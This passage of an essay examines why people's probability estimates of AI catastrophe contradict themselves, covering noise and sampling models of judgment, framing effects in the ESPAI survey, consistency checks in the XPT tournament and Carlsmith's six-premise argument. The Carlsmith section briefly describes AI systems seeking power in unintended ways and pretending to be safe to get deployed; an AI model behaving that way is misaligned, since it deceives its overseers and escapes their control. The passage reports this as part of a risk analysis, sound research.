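Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) used checks like these to give each person a score. Their paper *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* includes a test called Consistency in Risk Perception, which asks respondents for the probability that various things will happen to them during the next year, and then during the next five years. Some questions within each period are also related, such as those about visiting the dentist to fill a cavity and visiting for any reason, or about having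 a car accident and driving accident-free. The score is the share of such pairs that the respondent answers consistently.

A respondent who says an accident is more likely this year than in the next five years fails the test, and Mara's estimates for 2050 and 2100 would fail it too. But a person can pass many of the checks by giving the same number to both questions, and the score counts a one-point contradiction the same as a fifty-point one.

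A consistency score that stayed the same from year to year would suggest that consistency is a lasting trait, but it would not show that the person's probabilities are stable. Someone could double her estimate of every small risk between two sessions and get the same score if she also adjusted the complementary answers to match.

### Noise as a cause of contradictions

Tversky and Kahneman saw little evidence that people have a coherent system of beliefs that random errors disturb. They quoted and disagreed with the statistician Dennis Lindley, who believed that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out".

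Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, take Lindley's side. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by going through remembered episodes and counting those in which it happened. Each time she checks an episode, there is a probability *d* that she misreads it, so that a "yes" counts as a "no" or the reverse. If the event happened in a share *p* of the episodes, she correctly counts (1 − *d*)*p* of them and wrongly counts *d*(1 − *p*) of the others. Her average estimate is the sum of the two:

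average estimate = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

Suppose *d* is 0.05. A person whose memory supports a probability of 1% will report 0.9 × 1% + 5% = 5.9% on average. The errors are random, but they push small probabilities up because she has 99 chances to miscount a "no" for each chance to miss a "yes". They also pull a belief of 99% down to 94.1% on average, and leave a belief of 50% unchanged.

The same formula produces subadditivity. If exactly one of four possibilities must happen, their true probabilities sum to 1, but the average estimates sum to 0.9 × 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.10. With only two possibilities, the estimates sum to 0.9 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 = 1, which matches the finding that estimates for an event and its negation sum to about 1.

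Noise also produces conjunction fallacies. If a person's estimates of two events fluctuate around 10% and 9%, the estimate for the less likely event will sometimes be higher. In this model that can happen at most half the time, far less than the 85% for Linda and 91% for the physicians. Costello and Watts reply that other features of those tasks inflated the results, and that more careful experiments usually find rates of 50% or lower. It is hard to explain the 65% who chose the longer sequence of die rolls for real money this way. Costello and Watts acknowledge that the 50% limit would disappear if people made more errors in recalling conjunctions than in recalling single events.

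Their main evidence comes from combining several estimates so that the noise should cancel. For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Noise adds *d* to each of the four estimates. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the *d*s cancel and the expression should average zero even if every estimate in it is biased.

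Costello and Watts tested this on 83 people who had estimated the chances of various kinds of weather in Ireland, such as "cloudy", "cold", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". They broke the rule for "and" in 49% of cases and the corresponding rule for "or" in 51%. Yet the expression averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale, very close to zero. Its standard deviation across the 996 sets of answers was 27 points, so most sets were far from coherent.

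A second experiment, with 66 students, fit the model less well. The same expression averaged −3.90, and another expression that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasize that the combined average was −0.01, but it is that small because the two deviations canceled out. If the 594 values of each expression were independent, each average would be more than three standard errors from zero. They aren't fully independent, since each student supplied nine, so the evidence against the model is weaker than that.

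Other combinations in the second experiment leave one or two *d*s uncanceled. Those with one left over averaged 25 points and those with two averaged 51, close to the doubling the model predicts. People who lacked any grasp of the rules probably wouldn't produce such a regular pattern. Students with a higher *d* also committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57, though this is partly because both measures use the same conjunction estimates.

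These results put *d* at about 0.25, five times the value in the example above. At that value, someone who believed 1% would report 25.5% on average, and no one's average report could be below 25%. But the forecasters in Istanbul gave average estimates below 0.5%, and the median AI researcher in the 2023 ESPAI survey gave 5%. So the error rate for Irish weather can't also apply to rare catastrophes. Noise may push small probabilities upward, as the model predicts, but these experiments don't show how much it would raise an estimate of AI catastrophe.

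### Drawing samples from memory

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derived the same average estimates without assuming that people misread their memories. In their model, people recall or imagine a few cases and count those in which the event happens. Because a small sample can easily mislead, they adjust the result toward 50%, as if they had also counted a few extra cases with the event and the same number without it. This makes their estimates more accurate on average but somewhat less coherent.

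Suppose Mara's underlying belief in extinction is 1%. She imagines 18 futures, then adds two more, one with extinction and one without. If none of the 18 ends in extinction, she reports 1/20, or 5%. If one does, she reports 2/20, or 10%. The first happens 83% of the time and the second 15%, and her average answer is 5.9%, the same as in the noise model with *d* = 0.05. An interviewer who heard 5% one day and 10% another might conclude that her belief had doubled, when she had only imagined a different set of futures.

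This model can also explain why more than half of a group might commit a conjunction fallacy. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater allow that people may draw fewer samples for a conjunction than for a single event, and the adjustment has a bigger effect when there are fewer samples. For an event with a probability of 6%, 18 samples give an average answer of 10.4%. For a conjunction with a probability of 5%, eight samples give an average of 14%. A person who used these sample sizes would tend to rate the conjunction as more probable than the single event each time.

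The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and in two experiments Zhu, Sanborn and Chater found that their sampling model matched people's average answers better. In the simplest version of Costello and Watts's model, a person's answers vary by the same amount for every event, while in the sampling model they vary most for probabilities near 50% and less toward the extremes. *A Unified Explanation of Variability and Bias in Human Probability Judgments* (Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn, 2023) compared the averages and spreads of people's judgments and concluded that people draw small samples and adjust them.

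A small difference in percentage points can still be large in relative terms, as with Mara's 5% and 10%. The sampling model also explains very low estimates poorly. With one imaginary case of each kind added to her sample, Mara would need to imagine about a thousand futures before she could answer 0.1%. People who give such low numbers probably reach them in some other way, perhaps by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument or by comparing AI with another rare danger.

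### Contradictions that come and go

If noise or sampling causes many contradictions, incoherence and instability may have the same cause. Mara gave 10% to extinction and 6% to the wider event of extinction or disempowerment. Perhaps both numbers vary from day to day, and on another day she would have said 7% and 11%. If so, people whose answers vary most between occasions should also contradict themselves most.

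Costello and Watts didn't test this directly, because they calculated each student's *d* from contradictions among different questions, not from repeated answers to the same one. Nilsson and colleagues (2009), whose experiment Costello and Watts discuss, asked each question twice. Participants judged whether countries, singly and in pairs, had populations above a certain size. If random variation caused the conjunction fallacies, one might expect averaging each person's two answers to remove some of them, but the averages contained more fallacies than the individual answers.

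Costello and Watts attribute this to rounding. Participants' answers came in steps of ten points, so people often gave a single statement and a pair the same number, which doesn't break the rule. Suppose someone gives 30% to both in the first round, then 30% to the single statement and 40% to the pair in the second. Only the second round breaks the rule, but the averages, 30% and 35%, break it too. In a simulation with rounding, the rate of conjunction fallacies rose from 16% in the individual answers to 19% in the averages. Many people also give estimates of AI catastrophe in round numbers, so averaging two of Mara's interviews might not make her estimates more coherent.

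Even with exact numbers and many interviews, averaging would remove only some of the contradictions that noise produces. It would put a wider and a narrower event in the right order if people make errors at the same rate for both. But noise also raises the average estimate of small probabilities, so four parts that should sum to 100% would still sum to 110% when *d* is 0.05.

A researcher can test whether a contradiction is random by asking the same person the same pair of questions again. If Mara gives the wider event the lower probability in March and the higher one in June, noise is a plausible explanation. If she gives it the lower probability every time, the cause is more likely systematic, such as her picturing extinction vividly and disempowerment only vaguely.

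## Survey experiments on wording and answer format

Researchers can test whether wording affects estimates of AI catastrophe, as it does answers in the laboratory, by randomly assigning members of one group different versions of a question. AI Impacts, a research organization, does this in ESPAI, its survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

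At each stage of that survey, each respondent received a randomly chosen question or version of a question. Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the assignments at different stages were independent, except that each person kept the same answer format for all questions about dates.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. They may be unusually worried or unusually calm about AI, which would distort the medians. Comparisons between the randomly assigned versions are much less vulnerable to this problem. They could still be biased if one version made more people quit, but on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

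### Three versions of the extinction question

All three versions start with "What probability do you put on" and use the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the stated cause and in whether they include a time limit.

| Cause | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
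| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Each respondent saw only one of the three, so nobody had the chance to contradict themselves between versions.

The second median is puzzling because the first version covers every case the second does. If people go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused their extinction. The first version also covers other cases, such as someone deliberately using AI to design a weapon. The probability for the first version should therefore be at least as high, but its median was half as large. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, from only 149 and 162 people.

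The difference between the groups is smaller than it looks from the medians, because people tend to answer in round numbers and few seem to choose anything between 5% and 10%. In the first group, 53% answered below 10%, so the median was 5%. If another four in every hundred had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. The share answering 10% or more was 47% in the first group and 51% in the second. That gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and chance alone would produce one at least as wide about one time in ten.

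The evidence that researchers rate the narrower event as more probable is therefore weak. The evidence is better that they fail to rate the broader event as noticeably more probable, which they should do if they see any real danger in AI that people control. Similarly, people in the fault-tree experiments barely reacted to the causes missing from a diagram.

Naming the loss of control may have helped respondents imagine how a catastrophe would happen, as the invasion of Poland may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul. Or some may have misread the second version as asking how likely extinction would be if people were unable to control AI, in which case a higher answer would be coherent. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud while answering, which should have caught the most common misreadings but perhaps not all.

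Answers to the 100-year version show no sign of incoherence. The share of respondents answering 10% or more was six percentage points lower than for the version without a time limit. That is the direction the rules of probability require, and a gap that wide would be unusual by chance.

AI Impacts uses the same rules to combine the versions. Grace argues that if some researchers put the risk within a century at 5% or more, they presumably put the risk over all time at least that high, so the median view of the whole group is at least 5%. This is a reasonable account of what the researchers ought to believe, but it can fail to predict their answers. By the same reasoning, a median of 10% for loss of control implies a median of at least 10% for the general question, but the researchers who answered the general question gave a median of 5%.

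### The question everyone answered

Every respondent also answered a second kind of question, and so gave two figures for something like extinction. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

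The median for "extremely bad" was 5%. Grace and colleagues consider this close to the extinction answers, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people had in mind were extinction or permanent disempowerment. The means are further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general extinction question.

They also differ in an unexpected direction. Only 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% for extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" also covers other disasters and the question assumes that people will build the most capable kind of AI. The 1,321 people behind the 47% were a random part of the whole group, so about 38% of them should also have given "extremely bad" 10% or more. At least about 9% of the 1,321 must therefore be the same individuals putting extinction or disempowerment at 10% or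 more and extremely bad outcomes below 10%.

Some of them may have been coherent. A respondent might think that permanent disempowerment under well-meaning machines would be bad but not extremely bad, or that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that cannot do every task. The format may also have mattered. The extinction question mentions only the catastrophe, whereas dividing 100% among five outcomes requires a person to consider four alternatives to the worst one. Support theory predicts that spelling out the alternatives lowers the figure for the catastrophe.

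### Tasks, jobs and dates

ESPAI's largest framing effects are in estimates of when AI will reach human level. They show how strongly a question's form can affect AI researchers' answers, though they aren't evidence about catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task, would be feasible. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi asks whether researchers really expect the world to leave AI that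 is better than people at everything mostly unused for generations. He suspects they chose not to think about it very hard.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Naming that job would remind them of a particular reason why full automation might take a very long time. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would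 adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible.

Differences in meaning can't explain a second effect, which came from the answer format. For every milestone, half the respondents gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same kind of probability curve, so someone who expects an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years should put its probability within 20 years at 50% or more. But the 50% point was 17 years for respondents who named years and 34 years for those who named probabilities.

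| Basis of the 2023 estimate | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the years | 17 |
| Every task, respondents name the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both formats combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both formats combined | 93 |
| Projection from past progress in the respondent's own field | 19 |

The last row comes from a less direct method. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their field had come since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues extrapolated from that rate of progress.

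Changing the format moved the 50% date by 17 years, more than the 13 years that the combined forecast moved over a year of news that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate. They can still detect a change in opinion as long as the mix stays the same between rounds. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

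Most people who ask about AI catastrophe give a date and ask how likely it is by then. They could instead ask by what year the risk will reach 10%. If the question format affects catastrophe estimates as it affects estimates of AI timelines, the same person might express a quite different view.

Some changes in wording make little difference. Before asking whether society should give AI safety research more priority, Grace and colleagues showed half the 2023 respondents four examples of such research and the other half the same four plus a fifth about bias in AI systems. The two groups gave similar answers, so the researchers combined them.

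AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the forecasts reached a 50% chance of AI being able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The gap between the two dates had shrunk to 56 years but still had no clear explanation.

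The general extinction question had a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% this time. The mean for all three versions, with 1,489 respondents, was 18.2%, so the other two must together have averaged about 18%, though one may have been well above that and the other well below. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the combined median was only just 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25%. When answers vary this much, a small change in wording can easily shift the median even if most people's answers stay the same.

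### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The largest effect of answer format on extinction estimates comes from a survey of the public by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who also ran the XPT. When they asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, the median estimate was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers gave examples of improbable events, such as dying from a lightning strike (a 1-in-300,000 chance), and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of almost a million, enough to turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

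A rational person who truly believed the probability of extinction was 1 in 20 million would see at most a one in a million chance of her estimate ever reaching 5%. The two answers can't both be settled beliefs, and perhaps neither is, since many of the graduates may never have thought about the probability of extinction before the survey.

The follow-up changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the fall. Readers debated this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One blamed the format, arguing that people usually see percentages in questions such as who will win an election, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, and see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. To that reader, 0.1% sounds like a low risk of extinction, while the equivalent 1 in 1,000 sounds like a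 high one. Someone who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely might then express the same opinion with wildly different numbers depending on the format.

Another reader suspected that the examples caused the fall, and proposed an experiment to separate their effect from that of the answer format. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of tiny probabilities, such as a 0.00001% chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The other would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing ordinary risks, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. The first group's estimates should be very low if the examples caused the fall, and the second group's should be very low if the format did.

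The effect may be smaller among the people whose estimates of AI catastrophe get quoted. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, replied in a personal capacity that it probably affected the tournament's participants less. The employee reasoned that most of the experts had already formed views on these topics, so the format would influence them less. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, should also be more fluent with probabilities than educated members of the public. The employee added that the size of the effect had surprised everyone involved.

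The first reader agreed but pointed out that "less" could still be a lot. If the odds format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of ten thousand and the superforecasters' by a factor of a thousand, both groups would be less affected than the public, but their risk estimates would still be far lower.

The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI in the tournament was 0.38%. At least half of them therefore answered below 1% when giving percentages, so they evidently didn't feel confined to whole numbers. The AI experts' median was 3%, which doesn't show whether they felt confined to whole numbers.

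Grace defends the ESPAI results against the same worry. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and she would find it strange if they also meant tiny risks. She adds that if thinking more carefully led people to tiny numbers, researchers who have thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI should give lower estimates, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

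Her first argument deals with rounding but not with anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number or range that a person already has in mind. A respondent who feels that extinction is unlikely, but has no specific estimate, could choose 5% because it is near the bottom of the scale. The comparison with researchers who have thought more about the subject is better evidence against the idea that respondents privately believe the risk is tiny, but it isn't conclusive, because people who were already worried may have spent more time thinking about the subject.

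Grace wrote in October 2025 that, to her knowledge, researchers had observed the effect only once. She added that even if it turned out to be widespread, that would not settle whether the answers in odds were more reliable. The employee had mentioned a project at the institute on forecasting low probabilities, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with superforecasters or AI researchers.

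### How many people would contradict themselves

ESPAI assigned its formats at random, so its results show that the same researchers would, on average, have given later dates in one format than in the other. A comparison between groups doesn't show how many researchers would contradict themselves, or by how much.

The two versions of the extinction question without a time limit leave wide uncertainty about how many researchers would contradict themselves. If the shares of 47% and 51% were exact and a hundred researchers answered both questions separately, 51 would put extinction through loss of control at 10% or more, but only 47 would give that much to extinction from any AI advance. At least four would therefore give the narrower event 10% or more and the broader one less than 10%. All 51 might do so, because 53 researchers would put the broader event below 10%. Contradictions that don't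 cross the 10% line, such as 30% for the narrower event and 20% for the broader one, wouldn't show up in the shares.

The fall in the public's estimates is also hard to translate into individual changes, although it came from a follow-up and not from random assignment. The median would fall from 5% in the first survey to 1 in 20 million in the second if just two people in a hundred changed their answers that way, while 49 went from 0% to 1 in a billion and the other 49 went from 5% to 1 in 20, which is the same probability. Real answers were probably not split so neatly, but finding out how many people changed theirs by a factor of a million requires comparing each person's two answers.

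Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked people the same questions in two answer formats. They recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys, five of which included forecasting questions. In the first and last of those five, each person answered the same two sets of questions. Anyone who gave probabilities for a set the first time gave quantiles for it the second time, and vice versa. A quantile is the value a person expects a quantity to fall below with a given probability. The questions covered various general topics, not AI catastrophe.

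A similar study of catastrophe estimates could ask AI researchers for a percentage in one survey and odds in another. It would also need a group that answers in the same format both times, because some people would give a different number the second time anyway, and the study couldn't otherwise determine how much of the change came from the format.

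## Logical checks on the same forecaster

Unlike ESPAI, the XPT asked the same people about many overlapping events, which makes it possible to check individuals.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's arguments before finalizing their forecasts.

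The organizers gave prizes for well-argued explanations, and Karger and colleagues note that neither side changed the other's views much despite these incentives and four months of discussion. The organizers judged long-run forecasts by reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other skilled forecasters' answers, because nobody could collect a prize for accuracy after an extinction. None of these incentives directly rewarded participants for keeping their own forecasts consistent with one another. Participants also had many chances to make mistakes, since there were 59 questions and the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15.

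### Events inside other events

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction and the probability that it would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered for several dates up to 2100. They also estimated the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons, from natural causes other than disease, and from any cause.

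The rules that Mara broke, about periods and broader events, apply to nearly all of these figures. The exception is that AI catastrophe doesn't strictly include AI extinction, because humanity could die out so slowly that no five-year period includes 10% of the deaths. The figures for separate causes can add up to more than the total without contradiction, because causes can overlap. For example, an AI system might start a nuclear war that kills everyone.

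Superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100 were 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction, and AI experts' were 12% and 3%. Both groups' medians correctly put catastrophe above extinction, although some individuals' forecasts may not have.

The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published how many participants broke these rules. One participant later complained about teammates who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and about someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. The participant didn't know whether the organizers had removed such answers. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that some people made elementary mistakes even in a tournament designed for careful forecasting.

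In one survey, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and 1% if general or economically transformative AI arrives by 2070. To be consistent, a person who gave both figures would have to put the chance of such AI arriving by 2070 at 22.5% or less, because 22.5% of 1% is already 0.225%. But the two medians may come from different people, so they don't show that any one forecaster's answers implied this limit.

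### Forecasts of exactly zero

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, found that 7 of 163 individual XPT forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly 0, six of them from superforecasters. Five of 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause were also 0, all from superforecasters. To be consistent, anyone who gives 0 to extinction from any cause must also give 0 to extinction from AI. The totals are compatible with this, but they don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

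A forecast of 0 can be coherent, and it makes some of the checks easier to pass, because no broader event can have a lower probability. But a person who starts at 0 and updates by conditionalization must stay at 0 after learning anything she had considered possible, even that an AI system has just taken over a government. She should also be willing to sell, for a cent, a ticket that obliges her to pay everything she owns if AI causes extinction.

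Grilo calls these forecasts nonsensical and leaves them out of his averages, though he supposes the forecasters meant an extremely low risk. A single 0 would also make the group's geometric mean 0. Asking for forecasts as "1 in X" would avoid the problem, since no X gives a probability of exactly 0, but it might also change people's other answers, as it seems to have done with the public.

Grilo reports the remaining forecasts as annual risks. Converted to risks over the whole period to 2100, they have a median of about 1%, and the middle 90% range from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest is about one in 100 billion and the highest about 92%. Two forecasters near the bottom of this range could differ by a factor of a thousand and both still round their answers to 0%.

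### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasters calculate the probability of catastrophe from a chain of simpler claims, so that readers can see how they reached it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied six probabilities to get the 5% he later thought too low. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all the events have to happen by 2070.

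| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
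| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress. He puts the second at 80% because planning and awareness of power seem useful for many tasks, but collections of specialized systems might do the same work without being planners themselves.

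The third premise is one of the two Carlsmith doubts most. In its favor, developers select AI systems for how well they behave on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. But testing might reveal most problems before deployment, and liability or public anger might deter companies from releasing a system they don't trust. A system could pretend to be safe to get released, but Carlsmith considers this fairly specific behavior and doesn't know how common it would be.

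For the fourth, he expects less cautious developers to take risks and pressure others to follow, though earlier accidents may have taught everyone to be careful. He gives the fifth only 40% because $1 trillion of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

The product is a minimum for the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for cases like this. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish a new probability for each premise.

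He acknowledged that his original central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result varied between about 1% and 40%.

Small changes to each premise are enough to produce much of this instability. If Carlsmith felt slightly more pessimistic and raised his probability for each of the six premises by five percentage points, the product would be 8.4%, and if he lowered each by five points, it would be 3%. A change from 40% to 45% in a single premise would be unremarkable, but six such changes in the same direction multiply.

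Carlsmith also checked his answer by restating the argument with only three premises. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build the systems, a 35% chance that alignment will be much harder than building superficially attractive but dangerous systems, and a 20% chance that the deployed systems will cause an existential catastrophe. He again rounded the product to 5%.

Before rounding, though, the three-premise argument gives 4.55% and the six-premise argument 5.14%. The shorter argument doesn't require strong incentives or a first round of damage above $1 trillion, so it covers every future in which all six premises are true and should be at least as probable. Carlsmith's figures therefore break the rule about broader events by about 0.6 percentage points. He says small differences are "in the noise", and this one is too small to affect his conclusion. But it shows that even someone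 trying to keep several versions consistent can contradict himself slightly.

Another version describes how humanity could avoid the catastrophe. Carlsmith filled it in by subtracting each of his six probabilities from 100%, so the result had to agree with his original estimate. He could have detected a framing effect only by estimating the positive version before the negative one, and he acknowledges that he had become used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

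### Whether long chains give low answers

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces misleadingly low estimates, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could affect his own argument.

People are reluctant to say that anything is nearly certain. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't reach an estimate of catastrophe above 53% by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, or above 28% with twelve. She could lower her estimate just by dividing the same story into more steps.

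Another is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. Suppose Mara thinks AI is either hard or easy to control, with an even chance of each. If it's hard, each of four steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance. If it's easy, each has a 10% chance. Before learning anything, she gives every step 50%, and multiplying the four gives about 6%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, and the second step becomes 82% likely. The correct probability of all four is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or about 33%. If she treated the steps as unrelated, she would understate the risk by a factor of about five.

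Finally, a catastrophe could bypass some of the premises. Carlsmith accepts this and allows an extra percentage point or two for it.

He responds to the general charge by saying that a short argument can hide how many things need to happen. Some events do require many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't mean another is better. He meant his three-premise version to test for the first two biases, and it gave almost the same answer. That is limited reassurance, because he already knew the answer he was comparing it with.

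Conversely, a detailed story may make catastrophe seem more likely than it is, as the mention of an invasion of Poland may have done for the forecasters in Istanbul. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. His argument feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are also unusually concerned about it. He tried to account for both points in his probabilities, but only roughly.

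People can also use a chain to argue for a high estimate, by assuming that humanity will fail unless many things go right. If Mara never gives any step more than 90%, a chain of twelve steps toward catastrophe limits her estimate of the risk to 28%. With a chain of twelve conditions for survival, she could give survival at most 28%, so she would have to put the risk at 72% or more. She would get two incompatible answers from the same 90% limit, and multiplying correctly wouldn't help her choose between them.

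There is little evidence of how far the method changes a real person's answer, but one case comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that one participant had put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.2%. When this person worked through a series of questions from Carlsmith, the result was 0.002%, about a hundredth of the earlier estimate.

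The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the chain covers only some routes to catastrophe. Taken literally, though, they imply that about 99% of the risk comes from the other routes. The participant instead said the direct answer had been too high because of uncertainty about the distant future and a dislike of forecasting 0%. They then halved it to 0.1%, still about fifty times the result of the chain. A second participant lowered a direct estimate from 1.5% to 1% to match calculations on another question. Both participants' calculations were lower than their initial direct estimates, but neither case shows which was closer to the truth.

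### Skeptics and concerned participants

The collaboration took place in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety and generalist researchers expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

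Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world's population below one million or its annual economic output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously.

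Some skeptics changed their estimates after noticing what the question covered. One started at 0.1%, then rose to 0.3%, partly because they had thought too little about permanent economic collapse. They later realized that such a collapse would probably involve the death of at least 85% of humanity, and lowered the estimate to 0.2%. Even people who spent weeks on one carefully defined event changed their answers partly because they were still working out its definition.

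Throughout the project, participants also forecast possible cruxes, which are shorter-term questions whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. For each crux, they gave the probability of catastrophe, the probability that the crux would happen, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. From these, the researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux did not happen:

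P(catastrophe, given no crux) = [P(catastrophe) − P(crux) × P(catastrophe, given crux)] / [1 − P(crux)]

Mara's original answers about extinction and superhuman AI would fail this check because they imply an impossible −30% probability of extinction if superhuman AI doesn't arrive.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise any incoherent set, and dropped the 6 sets (of 647) that participants declined or failed to fix. They dropped another 7, for a total of 13 (2%), because the implied probability was exactly 0% or 100%, which they believed was a mistake, though it is possible. The total excludes contradictions that participants corrected when asked, and the researchers don't say how many there were.

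The check is also easy to pass. Someone who picked all three probabilities at random, with every value equally likely, would pass half the time. Passing was even easier for skeptics. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and a crux a 1% chance can give any figure up to 10% for catastrophe if the crux happens and still pass. Anyone who says that a crux would make no difference passes automatically. The result suggests that careful forecasters rarely leave a blatant contradiction uncorrected after someone points it out, but not that they rarely make one.

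### Forecasts over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including AI causing extinction, AI causing the population to fall by more than half, and AI making typical human well-being very low. The two groups' medians were much closer over a thousand years than up to 2100.

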